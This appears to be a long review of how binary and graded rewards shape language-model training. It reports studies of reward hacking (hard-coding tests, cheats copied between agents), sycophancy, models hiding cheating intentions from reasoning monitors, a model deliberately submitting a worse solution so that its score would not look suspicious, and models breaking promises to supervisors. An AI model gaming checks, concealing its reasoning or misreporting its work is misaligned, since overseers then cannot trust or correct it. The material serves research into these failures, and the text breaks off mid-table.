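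Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested binary and continuous rewards for factual accuracy by training Qwen3-8B with each. For the binary reward, a language model compares the whole response with documents retrieved from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. The main continuous alternative, VeriScore, splits the response into claims and gives the share that the documents support.

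| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Judge's rating of overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary, no contradictions | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The two factual rewards reduced errors by similar amounts, but VeriScore made the model much less helpful. The model learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to make general claims that were trivially true. If five of ten claims are right, the share of correct claims is 0.5, and adding ten true but irrelevant ones raises it to 0.75. The binary reward stays at 0 until all the errors are gone.

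A model can also exploit the binary reward by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, a response with ten claims is free of errors 35% of the time, and one with three claims 73% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and a penalty three times as strong prevented this. In the main experiment, the number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

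The two rewards in the table differ both in how they check facts and in whether they are graded. Two further runs help separate these effects. When Chen and colleagues asked the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a pass or fail, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles, which suggests that grading itself did harm. But when they made VeriScore binary with a cut-off of 0.5, the reward remained sensitive to style and the model still became less helpful. The binary reward in the table seems to have worked because it had only two values and also strictly checked the whole response.

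### Bounded scores and rubrics

A developer can also keep a graded reward but limit its range, so that no answer can earn an extreme score. In the hedging experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues clipped the most extreme 20% of scores. This worked well when 10% of the preferences were spurious but failed badly when 20% were. WorldPM's probability of beating the reference can't exceed 1, yet the policy still exploited it. Training can still reward a flaw often when scores are bounded, because the bound only limits how much an answer can gain from it.

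A rubric score also has a limited range. In the version that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The reward is therefore a graded score made of binary verdicts.

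Yang and colleagues found that policies exploited the cheap judge that scored them in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with this judge, and had a stronger model grade the same policy on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

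Generic criteria are part of the problem. If "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, a policy can earn the credit each time by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. Removing half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. This slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it, since the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

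### Thumbs up, thumbs down

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

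A click has only two values, so it has no small differences to exploit. But it records whether a person liked a response at that moment, and people can like being told they are right. If people approve of flattering responses more often, a policy trained on clicks will still learn to flatter.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt before the release that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Those ratings also measured what users liked, so they could easily have the same bias as the clicks.

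## How do models game a pass-or-fail check, and does the habit spread?

A program can pass unit tests without doing its task. Suppose a developer wants a median function and puts all ten tests in a file the model can read. The model could write a function that recognises the ten inputs and returns the expected outputs. That function would pass every test and fail on almost any other list. A model that can edit files could also change the tests, and one that can search the disk might find a stored solution.

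A pass-or-fail verifier gives a hard-coded function the same reward of 1 as a correct one. Both get the same advantage, so training makes both more likely.

### The effect of a single cheat on training

In the simple policy from the discussion of partial credit, an answer's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. When a cheat and an honest solution earn the same reward, the logit of the more common one therefore rises faster. If a model solves a problem honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats in 5%, the cheat's logit rises five times as fast. On a problem that the model usually solves honestly, the honest solution's logit rises faster. Cheating is most likely to become the model's main strategy on problems that are too hard for it or that have no honest solution.

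A faulty test creates a problem of the second kind. Suppose one of the ten tests expects a wrong answer, so a correct median function passes only nine. A group of eight answers contains one cheat, four correct functions and three broken ones. These are the advantages under GRPO:

| Answer | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheat | 10 | 1 | +2.65 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
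| Each correct function | 9 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.9 | +0.71 |
| Each broken function | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.2 | −1.29 |

The binary reward reinforces only the cheat and discourages correct functions as much as broken ones. The graded reward also ranks the cheat first, but it reinforces the correct functions too. This benefit disappears once the model improves enough that all seven honest functions are correct. They then score 0.9 and the cheat scores 1.0, but GRPO rescales this small difference, and the advantages return to +2.65 for the cheat and −0.38 for the honest functions. Partial credit also rewards partial cheating, since a function with seven hard-coded answers scores 0.7.

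This can begin even when the cheat is uncommon. If a model cheats in 7% of its attempts, 44% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one cheat.

### How often models cheat

*ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming problems by Zhong and colleagues, makes cheating easy to count. One expected value in each problem's visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. The instructions forbade agents to edit the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

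Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions that described a binary check: code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 out of 68 team agents cheated. Adding it to the instructions for lone agents led 30 out of 68 to cheat, even though an explicit rule forbade it.

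Cheating rates also depend on how easy the cheat is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle while a file containing the solution was on the disk. The experimenters hid the file at six levels of difficulty, from in plain sight to encrypted and buried among many folders, and ran each model 30 times per level. Cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models, qwen-3.6 and kimi-2.5, cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others. A low cheating rate may therefore show only that a model didn't find the cheat.

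Some models put a lot of effort into finding ways to game a check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. Højmark and colleagues also studied unreleased versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. On tasks built to bring out this behaviour, these versions looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples.

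### From one kind of cheat to others

Special-casing unit tests is a bigger problem if the habit spreads beyond programming. In 2024, researchers tested whether such habits spread, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had the model answer each question five times, fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward, and repeated the process 15 times. The four sets of training questions rewarded bad behaviour such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user held. On four other sets, which offered different ways to cheat, the trained model cheated 2.6 times as often as before. The increase was uneven, ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points.

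In 2025, Taylor and colleagues published *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset for training models on harmless cheats. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts 1,073 tasks of 35 types in the dataset, and only 100 of the tasks involve code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) notes that each prompt states how the answer will be graded and that the measure is easy to exploit. A prompt might ask for an essay and state that the grade depends on the number of keywords it contains. Taylor and colleagues reported that training on these cheats led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. But because the prompts make the flaw so obvious, cheating on these tasks doesn't show that a model would search for a flaw by itself.

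*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces a larger set of 8,993 tasks, which vary in how much harm the cheat does and whether there is oversight. Human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios with an available cheat worked as intended. After fine-tuning on cheats that did minor harm, a model also cheated successfully much more often on tasks outside that category. The model learned from examples of cheating, without any reward, so this kind of spread doesn't depend on whether a reward is binary or graded.

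A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined cheating that arose in production reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models more misaligned on unfamiliar prompts. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling a model in its prompt that a cheat is permitted reduces how much misbehaviour carries over to other situations, even though the cheat earns the same reward. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. A policy gradient raises the probability of a rewarded answer given its prompt, so rewarding a cheat after the model was asked for an honest solution strengthens whatever led it to ignore the request. If the cheat is permitted, the model can earn the reward while following its instructions.

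The wording of such prompts varies widely. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reproduces one that describes hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Another states that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use egregious hacks, so a model that cheated after reading it would be rewarded for acting like one. Permitting hacks is only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other settings, and it does not stop the model from learning the cheat.

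### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. Vaid gave teams a shared file that contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat from a live teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid planted up to three accepted cheats in the file:

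| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so it probably knew how to copy one. Models may rank differently in other settings. Hu and colleagues found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

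An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and also suggests that the system permits it. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the file's description of it. When agents were told that the code had been accepted, 96% copied it. That fell to 68% when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Permission therefore matters, but most agents used the method even after learning that it had been punished.

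In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 cheated (34%), far below the rate among agents that saw an accepted cheat. Because every agent in this experiment saw a cheat, we can't tell how many of the 59 would have cheated without seeing one.

These agents had fixed weights, so a "rejected" label couldn't make cheating less likely the way a penalty does during training. The label was only text beside a working example. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

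The habit also carried over to a second problem for which the shared file was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on the model still having the earlier conversation in its context.

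To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

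Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied it if the system had already accepted it. In a separate experiment with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

### A habit or a goal

Models that cheat in many settings may have learned many separate habits, or they may have learned to aim for reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not become a model's goal. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example derived from Turner, in which an AI learns to grab trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view.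 The AI can do this without any concept of the reward that established the habit.

Turner's view fits the mathematics of policy gradients, in which the reward changes the weights but is never an input to the network. A model rewarded for hard-coding answers might learn only to copy the expected output into its code whenever a test fails and that output is visible.

Even so, a model that has read about how developers train language models could learn to work out what a grader wants. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that it differs from reward hacking and gives an example of each combination:

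| | Does something unintended that earns reward | Acts as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about reward** | Hard-codes the tests after concluding that this will score higher | Decides against hard-coding because a grader would probably catch it |
| **Doesn't reason about reward** | A boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points | Solves the task without considering the score |

The two models in the right-hand column produce the same code, so a test of the code can't tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what a model has learned about its grader:

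1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on those documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each uses the first style.

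If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the pull of the grader is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The method leaves the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt that stated them as a test, even though stating them would be simpler. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

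They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from a single training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average influence grew during the run, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The differences in influence among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

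A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
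| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, and documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task barely changed that. Most of the gap comes from the documents in which the grader was described as rewarding honesty, which lowered the rate to 9%. This large improvement seems to depend on what the model expects the grader to reward, and it might disappear if that expectation changed.

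Training on reward hacking also increased the grader's influence on the models. The average gap in one coding style was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results count against the idea that training on rewards produces only habits that ignore the grader, though they are compatible with Turner's claim that reward *need* not become a goal. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. That is one person's attempt on one model, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or on how developers train it.

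### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training without ever earning a reward, as long as answers that show it tend to score higher. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training keeps answers in proportion to their reward $r$, the share of answers with trait $z$ changes by

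$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar r},$$

where the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward rise together, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest. One round of selection then raises the share that involve such reasoning from 20% to 27%. In the paper's simulations, traits linked to high reward spread and traits linked to low reward declined, although the reward function included neither. A trait that no answer showed couldn't spread at all.

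*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reasoning about reward would beat skills that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If all the tasks are of one kind, a skill specific to that kind can benefit from every update. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, each specific skill gets ten updates, while reasoning about reward can still benefit from all 1,000 because it works on every kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore outcompete narrower skills even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is varied enough.

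The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model some advantage on average, and that what the model learns about doing so transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which its author considers unrealistic. In the comments, readers objected that reasoning about the grader may take effort better spent on the task, and that harmless skills such as arithmetic also transfer widely, so varied training should favour those too.

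In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more or less common. They propose using these measurements to compare and test the qualitative arguments that have dominated the subject so far. This kind of selection requires only that a trait correlate with the reward, so it can happen with graded rewards as well as binary ones.

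### Cheats that get caught some of the time

If a checker catches only some cheats, cheating gets partial reinforcement. Partial reinforcement makes many animals more persistent, but it doesn't have that effect in policy gradient training, where the result depends on whether cheating earns more reward on average than honest work. The password that worked only half the time didn't earn enough reward for models to learn it.

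When a model can't solve a problem, an honest attempt earns 0. If the checker catches 80% of cheats and gives them 0 too, cheating still earns 0.2 on average, so training favours it. The model loses nothing by trying to cheat, because a reward of only 1 or 0 gives a caught cheat the same score as an honest failure. Adding a third value, −1 for a caught cheat, lowers the average reward for cheating to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and makes honest failure the better choice.

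In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes argues that such penalties can teach the wrong lesson. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and its effects, as both automatic checks and reward models do. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying. No checker catches everything, so training reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules".

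For example, suppose half of a model's tasks have close monitoring, which catches 90% of cheats, and the other half have weak monitoring, which catches 10%. The model gets a reward of 1 for a successful cheat, -1 for a caught one, and 0 for honest work.

| Policy | Close monitoring | Weak monitoring | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cheat | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
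| Cheat only under weak monitoring | 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

If the model can't tell tasks where cheating is detected from tasks where it isn't, it can't cheat selectively, and cheating gains nothing on average. If it can tell them apart, it earns the most reward by cheating only where it won't be detected. For much the same reason, a pigeon that gets food for pecking at a red key but not at a green one learns to peck only at the red key. Inconsistent detection is therefore dangerous mainly when the model can predict where cheating will be detected.

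The policy "cheat when monitoring looks weak" doesn't require a model to want reward, so Byrnes's argument is compatible with Turner's. The policy could be a habit triggered by context, like grabbing trash. One objection is that training should prefer the simpler rule of never cheating. Byrnes replies that game-playing systems can already learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

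Another remedy might be to set traps, known as honeypots, and penalise the model whenever it cheats in one. Byrnes responds with the example of a prisoner who is caught and punished for several escape attempts. He still wants to leave, and when a riot leaves the gates open, he does. The comparison assumes, without showing, that the model already wants to cheat, just as the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. A model might have no such desire, so whether the comparison applies depends on whether earlier training has already rewarded cheating.

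Some evidence suggests that penalties teach concealment. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that penalising only a model's final actions can also lead it to hide such reasoning, even on tasks it hadn't trained on. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it deliberately submitted a worse solution.

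These cases fall well short of the scheming that Byrnes predicts, in which an AI cooperates while it waits for a chance to escape control. His argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, which he says language models don't yet do. He thinks the damage from RLVR has been limited so far because its tasks have mostly given models little reason for long-term plotting, and because models start with good behaviour learned from human text. He thinks more RLVR would gradually dilute that behaviour.

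None of this evidence separates the effect of binary rewards from that of graded ones. Vaid kept the weights fixed, and Højmark and colleagues followed o3 through one run without varying how finely its rewards were graded. A direct test could use problems with faulty tests to train one copy of a model on pass-or-fail scores and another on the share of tests passed, then count how often each cheats on unrelated tasks.

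## What does each reward teach about uncertainty, variety and unfamiliar tasks?

A pass-or-fail check gives 1 to every answer that passes, whether the model was sure of it, guessed or cheated, and 0 to everything else, whether it is a confident mistake or an honest "I don't know". Policy gradient training responds only to differences in reward, so a binary reward does not teach a model to admit uncertainty, or to keep producing a variety of correct answers when one is enough.

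### Why a guess costs nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and a blank earns 0, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making.

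"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer must have a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which developers use to choose between models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions of ignorance. GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other answers −0.38, so it discourages admitting ignorance as much as guessing wrong.

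Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces confident falsehoods even without binary rewards. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also reproduce a chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, meaning how closely its confidence matched how often it was right. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which relied largely on human feedback, and less so afterwards.

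A preference score can also teach a model to claim too much or too little. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, policies trained with one reward model learned to invent more details, while policies trained with the other learned to leave most ordinary questions unanswered.

### Charging for mistakes

A penalty for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a mistake costs 3, answering earns on average

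$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. In general, a mistake must cost $t/(1-t)$ to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. That gives a cost of 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the cost for 75% as 2.)

A developer can get the same incentive without negative numbers by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. Scaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change GRPO's updates, so the two versions train a model identically.

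In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They published each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted for each wrong answer. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
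|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The last three columns are approximate because the published scores are rounded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but with a one-point penalty it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4. These models date from the second half of 2025. Their developers haven't published enough about their training to show how much of the difference in guessing comes from the type of reward.

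Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with the one-point penalty rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy in every case. The models also abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty for mistakes, but still far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

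### Training with three reward values

Some developers train with a penalty for wrong answers, using rewards such as +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. GRPO can distort the intended confidence threshold for answering because it normalizes rewards within each group of responses. If a group has seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", it contains only two reward values, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each mistake gets −0.38, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 3.

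*KARL* (2026) finds that groups of attempts with mistakes and abstentions but no correct answers dominate what a model learns about abstaining. With fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the model can start to abstain too often early in training and never recover. Once all eight attempts at a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the model can stop learning from a question it might have learned to answer.

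The problem seems to depend on the settings. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for abstaining during training, using the model's own sampled answers to estimate how well it knows the subject. This method beat fixed three-valued rewards on only 17 of 31 datasets, though it did not reduce accuracy.

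### Rewarding stated confidence

Abstention is itself a yes-or-no choice, and a model could instead say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

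$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.94 | −0.56 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly, and its average reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

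Some penalties for poor calibration can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is right half the time earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model honestly reports 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error.

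| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary-trained model's calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 almost exactly match the shares of questions it got wrong, as they would if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. It was better calibrated than the base model on HotpotQA only because it answered more questions correctly. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

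Both rewards used the same answer check, so the source of the reward doesn't explain the difference. But the binary reward didn't depend on stated confidence, so RLCR differs in what it measures as well as in how finely it is graded. A separate classifier trained to predict whether the binary-trained model was right reduced calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. Much of the information about which answers were reliable was therefore still available after binary training, although the model's stated confidence didn't reflect it.

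### What honesty costs in accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that RLCR can make a model less accurate. On AIME24, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% after training on binary rewards and 32.8% after RLCR. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the averages over five benchmarks were much closer, at 57.4% and 56.5%.

One possible reason is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, but seven state 100% confidence and one states 50%. The cautious response gets an advantage of −2.65, so training also discourages its reasoning, even though that reasoning was sound. Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers tend to be the correct ones, the update that raises accuracy most directly also increases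 the calibration error.

The proposed remedy gives the reasoning and answer the ordinary binary reward, and separately rewards the confidence statement for being close to a target. That target combines the answer's own result with the share of correct answers in its group. This method averaged 60.8% accuracy over the five benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for binary rewards.

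*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of training can learn only from the confidence values a model states. If a model nearly always states 95% confidence, it rarely tries 40% and so rarely earns a reward for it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models hack some confidence rewards on practical datasets, which Damani and colleagues had not shown. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes a differentiable readout of confidence instead of having the model state it in words.

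### Many ways to earn full reward

Ties among correct answers affect variety. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), the starting point is that a model can earn full binary reward in infinitely many ways. It can always give one correct answer, or split its attempts among several in any proportion. The paper illustrates this with a prompt that has five possible answers, of which the first three are correct:

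| | Base model | Only correct answers | One answer | Varied | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 10% | 20% | 100% | 19% | 5% |
| Second (correct) | 22% | 44% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Third (correct) | 18% | 36% | 0% | 33% | 88% |
| Fourth (wrong) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Fifth (wrong) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.44 | 1.22 |

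The second column of percentages shows the base model restricted to its correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Reward alone is no basis for preferring it to the policy that always gives the first answer, since both earn 1.

A small KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, breaks this tie in favour of the filtered model, which is closer to the base model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling, so the correct answers keep their relative proportions. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of a wrong answer also falls towards zero, and the best policy approaches the filtered model.

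This holds only if the model can represent that policy and training reaches it. Otherwise, a low penalty may favour a much less varied policy. In the example, the concentrated policy scores higher than the varied one once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, because its extra 0.05 of reward then outweighs the penalty for being further from the base model.

Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last symbol matches its first, but the model chooses each new symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. One easy way to succeed every time is to copy the previous symbol, which gives 000, 111 or 222.

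| KL coefficient $\beta$ | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of attempts, the rest spread over many sequences |
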